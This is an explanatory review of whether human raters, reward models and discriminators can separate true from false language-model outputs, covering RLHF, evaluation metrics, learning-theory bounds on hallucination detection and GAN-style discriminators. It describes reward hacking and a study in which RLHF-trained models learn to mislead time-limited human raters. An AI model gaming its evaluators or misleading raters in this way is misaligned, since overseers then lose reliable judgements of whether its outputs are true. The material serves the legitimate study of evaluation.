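# Whether discriminators and human raters can tell true model outputs from false ones

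## What it means to judge whether a model's output is true

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns in the text it was trained on. Such models answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Much of their output is correct, but some is false and reads just like the rest. Developers therefore rely on judges, which are people or programs that decide whether an output is true or which of two outputs is better. Developers use these verdicts to compare and train models, so a model can learn a mistake that a judge makes often enough.

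Both people and programs can judge a model's outputs. A rater is a person who assesses outputs for a developer or researcher. A discriminator is a classifier, a program trained to sort outputs into two classes, such as real and generated or true and false. A model judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs, and a probe is a small classifier that uses the numerical activity inside a model instead of its text. Researchers evaluate each judge by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, which in practice is the best available record of whether each output is correct.

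### Plausible falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible for a computer scientist but none correct. A reader can't tell from the wording that these answers are false, and has to know the facts or look them up.

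A plausible falsehood is a false statement that reads like a true one. When a model states one as fact, it is usually called a hallucination. The model could instead have abstained by declining to answer or saying that it did not know. In the birthday case, it was invited to abstain.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) proposes to count any statement, made without qualifying language, that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. This rule is workable for building a test, but it makes the expert's verdict part of the definition, so it makes little sense to ask how many hallucinations the experts miss. That question does make sense if a hallucination is defined more narrowly as a plausible falsehood, because that definition does not depend on an expert's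 verdict.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models distinguishes sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, from performative assertions, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view. Performative assertions, such as those in role-play or a persuasive essay written to order, do not count as lies under the constitution. Nor does Anthropic consider it deceptive to explain what a tarot card means to someone who asks, since the answer is clearly given within the practice of tarot reading and makes no claim that tarot works. A judge therefore needs to see the request as well as the output, because an invented citation that is harmless in a novel would be a falsehood in a literature review.

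### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers call an output's agreement with the world factuality and its agreement with a given source faithfulness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the agency rejected the vaccine would contradict both the article and the world. However, an output can be faithful without being factual, or the reverse. If the article had misprinted the year, a summary that repeated the misprint would match its source but be false. Correcting the year would make the summary true, but the article would not support it.

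Whether an output is true is a separate question from whether a source supports it. A rater can check a summary against an article by reading both, but needs knowledge of the world to check whether the summary is true. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They counted invented additions in tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, and used a benchmark of questions called TruthfulQA to measure truthfulness in general.

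Some outputs cannot clearly be called true or false. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies a response as a factual hallucination if it appears factual but no known evidence can confirm it. A judge who must choose between true and false has no good option for such a response, and two careful judges may well disagree.

A judge may instead be answering the easier question of whether the output sounds right. This takes no research and often works, since badly garbled text tends to be wrong, but it cannot catch plausible falsehoods. In their mathematical analysis, Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible text, which they divide into valid text and errors, so a judge could not separate the two by whether they sound right.

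Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is true. A discriminator could identify machine-written text perfectly and still be useless for judging truth, because people and models both write true and false statements. It helps only to the extent that false model outputs show signs of machine authorship that true ones lack.

Even with clear instructions, raters confuse whether a response is true with whether it is good in other ways. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error separately, including factual errors and misreporting of the request. The researchers also included decoys, which were responses the same model had written for a different request. A decoy is irrelevant to the new request, but its facts are no less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge factuality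 in absolute terms. The raters still marked the decoys down for factuality. The researchers suspect that people form an early impression that a response is bad and then find errors to match.

### How verdicts become a training signal

The main route from human verdicts to model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that developers have already taught to follow instructions, usually by training it on example answers. Then it proceeds in three steps:

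1. Raters see two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, or rank them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes any output and returns a single number.
3. Developers adjust the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, so that its outputs earn higher numbers from the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a team of 40 contractors to compare model outputs when training the InstructGPT models. The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. The last training step used another 31,000 prompts without human labels, and a reward model scored the outputs instead. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and themselves.

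Those preferences don't establish that an answer is true. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often incorrect. It only has to beat the alternative, perhaps by being clearer or less wrong, and sometimes every answer is wrong. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and in some domains, such as mathematics, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check of the answer, but most factual prose has no check that is as easy to run.

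*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards that could all be carelessly called "quality": actual correctness, the rater's verdict, and the proxy for that verdict used in training. The paper's programming experiment shows how much the three can differ. A program was correct if it passed all of a set of tests (34 on average) that people had designed without a time limit. The raters, students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the proxy on what raters did. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

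A program can pass two easy tests and fail the other 32, but the proxy still matched the raters' verdicts fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness and the raters' verdicts.

Raters misjudge correctness because they lack time or knowledge, or take shortcuts. A trained proxy, such as a reward model, departs from the raters' verdicts because developers estimate it from a limited set of comparisons and then optimise it as though it were the goal itself, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Wen and colleagues argue that a policy which fools only the proxy does less harm, since people can still recognise the bad output and reject it. But a proxy that learns from raters also learns their weaknesses.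 If raters fall for confident but empty arguments, the proxy may learn to score such arguments highly, and a policy that produces them will then mislead both.

### Measuring a judge

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the ground truth. The false acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues and many others call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as right. When a judge picks one of two outputs, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks correctly, and random guessing gets 50% on average.

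Many programs return a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which an output counts as true. Raising the cut-off accepts fewer false outputs but also rejects more true ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots the share of true outputs accepted against the share of false outputs accepted as the cut-off changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn true output scores higher than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

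None of these figures tells a user how far to trust an accepted answer. That depends on the mix of answers the judge sees. Take a judge who accepts 90% of true answers and 50% of false ones, and give it two batches of 1,000:

| | 100 of 1,000 false | 400 of 1,000 false |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 810 | 540 |
| False answers accepted | 50 | 200 |
| All answers accepted | 860 | 740 |
| False share of accepted answers | 5.8% | 27% |
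| Accuracy | 86% | 74% |

The judge has the same false acceptance rate (50%) and AUROC (0.70) in both columns, but about one in 17 of the answers it accepts is false in the first batch, compared with more than one in four in the second. Accuracy is also misleading, because a judge who accepted every answer would score 90% on the first batch, higher than the 86% in the table, without catching any false answers.

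### Failing to see an error, and failing to mind it

A judge who approves a false answer may have been unable to tell that it was false. Alternatively, the judge may have noticed, or could easily have noticed, but preferred the answer for its detail or tone. A record of choices does not distinguish these two cases, so a reward model trained on that record cannot separate them.

Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of model outputs and compared the errors crowdworkers marked with their own careful annotation. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive, which looks like an inability to tell true claims from false ones. In a separate analysis, the researchers related overall quality scores to the errors present. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it only a little. Because one group of people gave the overall scores and another marked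 the errors, the scorers may have missed the factual errors rather than been indifferent to them.

Kalai and colleagues describe a clearer case of grading that fails to weigh truth. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even if the grader has a perfect answer key, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure. More time or better sources may help a rater who cannot tell whether an answer is true, but fixing this problem requires changing the scoring rule.

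### Why training is the harder test

When researchers use a judge only to measure a finished model, the mix of outputs is fixed, and so is the judge's error rate. Training against the judge shifts the mix towards outputs the judge accepts. In the earlier batch, the judge accepted 50 of the 100 false answers. If the policy learns to produce fewer of the kinds of falsehood the judge rejects and more of the kinds it accepts, the false acceptance rate rises from 50% towards 100%, even though the judge has not changed.

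*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model has three possible outputs for a prompt. It produces two of them 49% of the time each, with true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third 2% of the time, with an acceptability of 0.4. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly but scores the rare one highest because it has a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards. Testing the reward model on random pairs of outputs would miss the rare one about 96% of the time, so the reward model would look accurate. But a policy trained to fully maximize reward would always produce the rare output, lowering average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

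This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this usually happens. Early in training, high reward does go with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's outputs the reward-model generalisation gap. It also cautions that Goodhart's law is not a theorem about every reward model, so the damage has to be measured in each case.

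Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through the optimisation step. New ratings help the reward model predict raters' judgments, but do not by themselves make those judgments more accurate. By that stage, the false outputs raters see come from a policy that has already been optimised once for their approval.

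## What learning theory says about detecting falsehood

Since training can exploit a judge's mistakes, it matters whether a judge that makes very few is possible. Two results from learning theory, which studies what an algorithm can infer from a given kind of data, bear on this. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors a language model makes when generating text to the errors it makes when classifying text as valid or invalid. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector that has seen only true statements can work out whether a model produces false ones. Both results are theorems about idealised settings, so their relevance to real judges depends on how well the assumptions fit them.

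### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They consider a base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the text in a large corpus. They assume that this corpus contains no errors. Real corpora contain errors, so the assumption favours the model, and any errors it still makes must have another cause.

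The researchers then define the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a classifier has to sort texts into valid ones and errors. Half of the texts come from the training distribution and are therefore valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.

Any language model can serve as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Texts with a higher probability count as valid, and all others count as errors. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, and err the share of errors among the texts the model generates. Then

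err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of training text above it. Anyone with samples of both can estimate δ by counting how many of each fall above the cut-off.

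The proof covers the two mistakes the classifier can make: accepting errors as valid and rejecting valid text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all possible errors, those errors make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. For the second mistake, suppose a tenth of the training text has a probability at or below this cut-off. A calibrated model then puts about a tenth of its own output there too. Valid texts can contribute only a little to that tenth, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

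Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to text in the corpus. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the cut-off, scaling all the probabilities above it by a common factor would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore have a small δ if its training has come close to a minimum. OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. This fits the expectation, though OpenAI's measurements are not of δ itself.

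### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

The birthday question is a good test case because it has 364 wrong dates for every right one. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. The table applies the bound to four hypothetical models, assuming the training text always gives a date.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
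| Has learned no birthdays and guesses at random | 0.50 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Has learned half and guesses the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Has learned half and abstains on the rest | 0.25 | 0.50 | none | 0% |
| Has learned all | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |

In the top row, each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the correct ones, and its error rate is one half. The two models that have learned half the birthdays have the same classification error, but only the one that guesses makes errors when it generates text. The other avoids them by abstaining much more often than the training text does, which makes it miscalibrated. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never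 hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else.

Applying the bound to a real corpus requires an estimate of how many facts the model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proposed using the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. A typical example in their paper is that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A reader could not work out from the rest of the corpus whether such a sentence is true. They considered models without prompts or abstentions, and the later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to include both.

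The estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the share of past observations that occurred only once as the probability that the next observation will be something new. If a corpus mentions Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice and two other people's once each, two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so about 20% of further mentions should be of birthdays not yet in the corpus. A calibrated model assigns about this much probability to birthdays it has not seen, and nearly all the dates it could produce for them are wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

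The theorem's bound is weaker for small training sets. With a probability of at least 99%, a calibrated model's error rate is at least the one-off share minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a million examples the subtracted term is about 12 percentage points, so a one-off share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. For 100 million examples the term falls to 1.5 points. The bound cannot be much stronger in this setting, because Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate barely above the one-off share.

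A classifier may also fail because the model is poorly suited to the task, even when the information it needs is available. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model cannot tell them apart and must get at least half of the completions wrong, however much text it has seen. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can fix errors like these, but it would not help with a birthday that the corpus never mentions.

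### How far the bound reaches

The bound shows that classification errors imply generation errors, but it does not prove that classification always fails. Classification error can be close to zero for spelling or for a birthday as widely reported as Einstein's, in which case the bound implies nothing about the model's output.

The bound also concerns only one classifier, which applies a fixed cut-off to the model's own probabilities. A judge with a register of births could classify every birthday correctly while the model continued to guess. The errors in the Is-It-Valid test are also random, unlike those of a policy trained against a judge.

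Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, because most articles appear in a corpus many times. Models invent them anyway, which Kalai and Vempala suggest may be due to limited capacity. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out what limited capacity implies. They assume that the model has seen every fact and that everything else counts as false, so the model only has to remember which claims it has seen. They ask how much memory this takes when the facts follow no pattern and are rare among plausible claims.

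A program that accepts every fact and a share ε of the false claims needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. A false acceptance rate of 1% takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of the rate adds one bit. Even 1% may be too high, because there are so many false claims. If 1,000 of a million plausible claims were facts, a program with that rate would accept all 1,000 facts and about 10,000 falsehoods.

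Guo and Li also find the best way to use limited memory when the aim is to minimise log loss, the usual measure for probability estimates. The optimal program gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims zero confidence, but gives the rest the same confidence as facts. No cut-off can separate those remaining false claims from facts, and a cut-off high enough to reject them would reject the facts too. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on invented identity numbers and real book numbers. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) also finds that confidence cut-offs miss some errors, because many models become confident in wrong outputs that fit a spurious correlation in their training data.

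These limits apply to what a program can hold in its own memory. Guo and Li note that access to an outside source removes them. This is one reason to expect a judge who can look things up to do better than one who cannot.

### Detection from true statements alone

Karbasi and colleagues ask what would still limit a detector that had unlimited memory, time and computing power. They represent a possible world by the set of statements that are true in it, which they call a language. The detector has a list of candidate languages. The list may be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One candidate is the true language, K, but the detector does not know which.

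An opponent picks K and presents its statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every statement in K eventually appears. G is the set of everything the model can output, and the detector can check whether any given statement belongs to G. After each new statement, the detector gives a verdict on the whole model, either that everything in G is true or that G contains at least one falsehood. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, for every choice of K, G and order, its verdicts are all correct from some point on. It does not have to identify when it has reached that point.

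The researchers illustrate the definitions with whole numbers. Each candidate language consists of the multiples of some number, and K is the set of even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 makes no errors, although it leaves out many true statements, such as 2 and 6. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 makes errors, such as 3 and 9. The detector should eventually pass the first model and fail the second.

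This collection meets Karbasi and colleagues' criterion for detection, so their statement that no detector exists for it appears to be a slip. The detector can guess the smallest number it has seen so far. Once the opponent has listed 2, the guess stays at 2, and the detector can check the model's outputs against the even numbers.

One collection that defeats every detector goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work, which *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) summarises. It contains every finite set of whole numbers and the set of all whole numbers. Suppose the model can output any whole number, and the opponent starts by reading out 1 repeatedly. If the opponent never read out anything else, K would contain only 1 and the model would be hallucinating, so a working detector must eventually report hallucination. The opponent then adds 2, repeating 1 and 2 until the detector reports hallucination again, then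 adds 3, and so on forever. The opponent therefore reads out every whole number, so K is the set of all whole numbers and the model makes no errors, yet the detector reports hallucination infinitely often. This holds however the detector works, so a more powerful one would fail too.

A detector given only true statements can never rule out a candidate that contains all of K plus some falsehoods, because that candidate contains every statement the detector receives. The detector can rule out a candidate that lacks a true statement once the opponent presents that statement.

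Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections in which an algorithm can identify K, meaning that it settles on the right candidate after finitely many mistakes. One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector goes through all possible statements in turn, looking for one in G but not in K. If the model produces any falsehood, the search finds one after finitely many steps.

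The other half turns a detector into an identifier. The algorithm drops every candidate that lacks a statement the opponent has read out. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were a model's output. A candidate that is too large contains falsehoods, so the detector eventually flags it. The algorithm chooses the first unflagged candidate left on the list, and in time this is K.

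Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections allow identification. Each candidate must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 alone is enough. In Gold's collection, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite sample from it is a smaller candidate. Karbasi and colleagues consider this condition so demanding that detection from true statements is typically impossible. That is a judgement about which collections resemble real knowledge, and it does not follow from the theorem. The result also does not limit how accurate a practical detector can be, because a detector can count as failing even if it would do well on most models and most orderings.

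The two theories differ on whether generation or detection is harder because they compare different tasks. Kalai and colleagues say generating valid text is harder than classifying it. In the setting of Karbasi and colleagues, detection is harder, because Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that an algorithm can learn to produce new true statements for every countable collection of infinite languages. Their generator can keep to a safe part of the language, as *Why Code, Why Now* explains, and never has to find the boundary between true and false statements. The base model in Kalai and colleagues' Is-It-Valid analysis must match the whole range of its training text, including facts that rarely appear there. The classification test also provides labelled errors, which Karbasi and colleagues have so far withheld from the detector.

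### What labelled falsehoods add

Karbasi and colleagues next let the opponent present every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label on each. With these labels, a simple detector exists for every countable collection. It keeps a list of the statements labelled false and checks whether the model can output any of them. A model that makes no errors never matches the list. If a model can output a falsehood, that statement eventually appears on the list and the detector catches it.

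This detector works by lookup, so it catches a falsehood only after someone has labelled that exact statement. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates an older theorem of Gold's that gives a better reason to value labelled falsehoods. With correct labels on both true and false statements, an algorithm can identify K in every countable collection by choosing the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. The labels rule out a candidate that is too large as soon as one of its extra statements appears with the label "false". After the algorithm has settled on K, it also correctly judges statements nobody has labelled.

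Karbasi and colleagues take their result as theoretical support for RLHF, since raters give feedback on bad outputs. The match is loose, because a rater's preference does not label either answer true or false. Li and colleagues study pairs in which exactly one statement is true, but the learner is not told which. A rater's preference does pick out one answer, but with no guarantee that it is true and the other false. Even the pairs that Li and colleagues study are not always enough to identify the true world. If the candidates include a world and its exact opposite, both produce the same pairs, and no algorithm can choose between them.

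### Finite data and wrong labels

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the negative result more convincing, because if a detector fails with clean data, unlimited time and no prompts to take into account, detection should be even harder in practice. The same simplifications make the positive result less useful. Whether a date of birth is correct, for instance, depends on whose it is, so a real detector needs labels for question-answer pairs, which far outnumber the answers alone.

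A detector that succeeds in the limit eventually reaches a point after which its verdicts are right, but this guarantee doesn't bound the number of examples it needs to get there. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that the amount of data needed may depend on the target and on the order in which examples arrive. A user could run such a detector for years without knowing whether it had reached that point. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a reliable detector needs.

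Work on neighbouring problems gives some idea of how much data and computation detecting falsehood may require. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves lower bounds for a learner that has true examples and an unlabelled mixture. No matter how many true examples the learner has, the number of unlabelled examples it needs grows at least with the inverse square of the error it can tolerate, so halving the error quadruples the minimum. Kalai and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Steve Hanneke and others in which a validity oracle, such as a person, judges selected outputs. The method needs a reasonable number of answers but is not computationally efficient.

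Another obstacle is that the verdict is all-or-nothing. Kalai and Vempala observe that language models commonly give every string a positive probability. If G includes everything a model could output, it always contains a falsehood, so the correct verdict is always that the model hallucinates. Users, however, care about how often it does. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector can tell when the density of falsehoods exceeds a threshold. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, make a similar change for generators, which may keep making errors forever as long as the error rate stays below a given level, but their theorems do not cover detection.

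The most fragile assumption is that every label is correct. If a true statement is labeled "false" and the model can output it, the lookup detector will report errors forever, even if the model makes none. A better detector cannot always fix this. If two possible worlds differ only in whether one statement is true, and each statement receives one label, then mislabeling that statement makes the data from one world identical to correct data from the other. Karbasi and colleagues list noisy negative examples as an open problem.

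Li and colleagues come closest to addressing the detection of falsehood, although they study identification and generation instead. In one of their examples, every statement is true except one, and the learner has to find the exception. If the learner hears only true statements, it can succeed by always guessing the first statement on a fixed list that it has not yet heard. If a single falsehood may slip in, it could be the exception itself. The learner would then hear every statement, whichever one was false, and could not identify the exception. Pairs work better because a correct pair contains one true statement and one false one, so it always includes the exception. By counting how many pairs leave out each statement, the learner can find the exception despite any finite number of wrong pairs.

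That tolerance ends when the number of wrong pairs has no limit. Li and colleagues prove that no two candidates can then be told apart, even if wrong pairs become steadily rarer and their total grows extremely slowly. Human raters with a steady error rate of 5% would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 labels and 50,000 in a million, and that growth is far beyond anything the theorem allows.

However, the theorem assumes an opponent who places the mistakes where they do the most harm. If raters erred independently and at random, combining several labels per statement would remove most of the mistakes. Raters' errors on plausible falsehoods are likely to fall between these cases, since a statement that misleads one rater may well mislead others. Optimising against the raters moves the data closer to the worst case that the theorem assumes.

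## Discriminators that compare model text with real text

Someone has to check each statement to label it true or false, but labelling texts by their source takes almost no work. A developer takes a collection of human writing, generates a second collection with a model, and already knows which is which. Adversarial training uses these labels to train a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a text is real, meaning that it came from the human collection. A generator produces texts and receives the discriminator's estimate as its reward. The two are trained in turns, so the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest output while the generator learns to raise its score.

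### What an ideal discriminator measures

Suppose the discriminator sees real and generated texts equally often. Let p_data(x) be the probability of text x in the real collection, p_model(x) its probability under the generator, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate that x is real. The discriminator earns log D(x) when the text is real and log(1 − D(x)) when it is generated, so the text x contributes on average an amount proportional to

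p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_model(x) · log(1 − D(x)).

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets the search for the best D as an exercise, on the assumption that D can take a separate value for every text. Each text then poses its own small problem, which *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) solves by setting the derivative to zero. The derivative is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_model(x)/(1 − D(x)), and it vanishes when

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)).

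Truth does not appear in this formula. It can affect the score only by affecting how often people or the model write the statement. Take a popular misconception that is more common in the data than in the model's output, and a true statement that is rare in both:

| | Probability in the data | Probability in the model | D(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular misconception | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| True but rare statement | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

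The ideal discriminator scores the misconception three times as high as the truth, which trains the generator to state the misconception more often and the truth less often. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, proves that the only optimum is a generator that matches the data exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every text. In the example, the finished model states the misconception 3% of the time, 30 times as often as the true statement.

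If the real collection contains no falsehoods, p_data is zero for every false statement, so the ideal discriminator gives a score of zero to any falsehood the model produces. But it also gives zero to every true statement the collection lacks. In practice, a discriminator cannot hold a separate value for each text, because most of the texts it scores are new to it. It has to generalise from features that real texts share, and if sentence length separates the two collections better than accuracy does, training will favour sentence length.

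### Grover and the traces of machine writing

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, date and outlet. They then trained it as a discriminator on 5,000 human articles and 5,000 of its own, labelled by source. The largest version classified 92% of test articles correctly when the largest generator had written the machine ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The best discriminator built on another model reached 73% according to the paper's abstract, and 70% according to its detailed results.

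The researchers traced this success to two side effects of how models generate text. Grover had trained only on human prose, so when it continued from its own words, small oddities built up and longer articles drifted further from human writing. The usual remedy is to choose each word only from the most probable candidates, such as those that make up 96% of the total probability. This also makes the text detectable, because people do not write under such a restriction. If 4% of a person's words fall outside the permitted range, a 100-word passage has only a 1.7% chance (0.96^100) of staying within it. A discriminator that can detect the cut-off can therefore recognise machine text by its lack of surprising words.

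Neither trace depends on whether the article is true. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their discriminators mainly use "distributional features rather than evidence". In their experiment, "fake" meant machine-written, so the 92% measures how well Grover identifies authorship.

### The stylometry experiment

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether the same discriminator could identify falsehood. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, had shown some success at detecting human deception, since people tend to write differently when they lie.

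The researchers started from CNN articles that came with questions and answers, and had Grover write a one-sentence answer to each question. Annotators discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and marked the rest as true or false. The researchers deleted the sentence that revealed the answer from each article, then trained the largest Grover discriminator to separate Grover's false answers from its true ones. In a second version, the true answers came from the human-written articles, so the discriminator could separate true from false just by detecting which answers Grover wrote.

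In a separate test, they altered *New York Times* articles by deleting some occurrences of "not" or "no" and inserting the same number elsewhere, in places where a negation was plausible according to a language model. For comparison, they had a model add one sentence to otherwise human-written articles.

| Task for the discriminator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detect one machine-written sentence at the end of a human article | 95% |
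| Separate Grover's answers from human answers | 83% |
| Separate Grover's false answers from its true ones | 71% |
| Detect ten changed negations in a human article | 65% |
| Detect two changed negations in a human article | 53% |

The drop from 83% to 71% is the most useful comparison, because the questions and the generator stayed the same. Even 71% somewhat overstates the discriminator's ability to detect false answers. Annotators marked an answer as false if any part of it was false, so false answers were longer on average, and a classifier that used only length reached 56% accuracy. On false answers of up to ten words, the discriminator's accuracy fell to 62%. Its false acceptance rate over all the answers was 29%.

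The discriminator accepted 53% of the altered articles when ten negations were changed. The labels in this test are less reliable, though, because the added negation had changed the meaning of only 60% of the altered articles that human participants had accepted and the researchers then examined.

Two volunteers also tried to separate Grover's true answers from its false ones, on about 100 examples. The volunteer who had only the text got an F1 score of 0.68, close to the discriminator's 0.71. F1 balances missed falsehoods against false alarms. The other volunteer could consult outside sources and scored 0.84. Part of that gap may come from differences between the two people, but it fits the theoretical expectation that a judge who can look things up has an advantage.

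Schuster and colleagues conclude that a language model writes in much the same style whether its statements are true or false. They add that once honest writers use the same models, knowing that a text is machine-written is little help in judging whether to trust it. This objection has grown stronger as such use has become common.

*Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) introduced DIDAN, a detector that uses the names in an article to check its text against its images and captions. A mismatch is better evidence of falsehood than phrasing is, but a false article whose text agrees with its pictures would still pass.

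The generators and discriminators in both 2019 studies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the percentages describe the technology of that year. The formula for the ideal discriminator still applies. A stronger discriminator trained on the same labels comes closer to that ideal, which measures how much more often a statement occurs in one collection than in the other.

### From text GANs to learned rewards

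A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a generator and a discriminator trained together. The approach suited images better than text. An image generator can adjust each pixel slightly to improve its score from the discriminator, but a text generator picks whole words, which can't be adjusted slightly. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes the two available ways to estimate the right adjustment, one correct on average but very noisy and the other steadier but biased. Text GANs also suffered from mode collapse, in which a generator settles on a few outputs, and most of them needed ordinary pretraining before adversarial training could begin. Pretraining alone was already producing good text, so there was little reason to add adversarial training.

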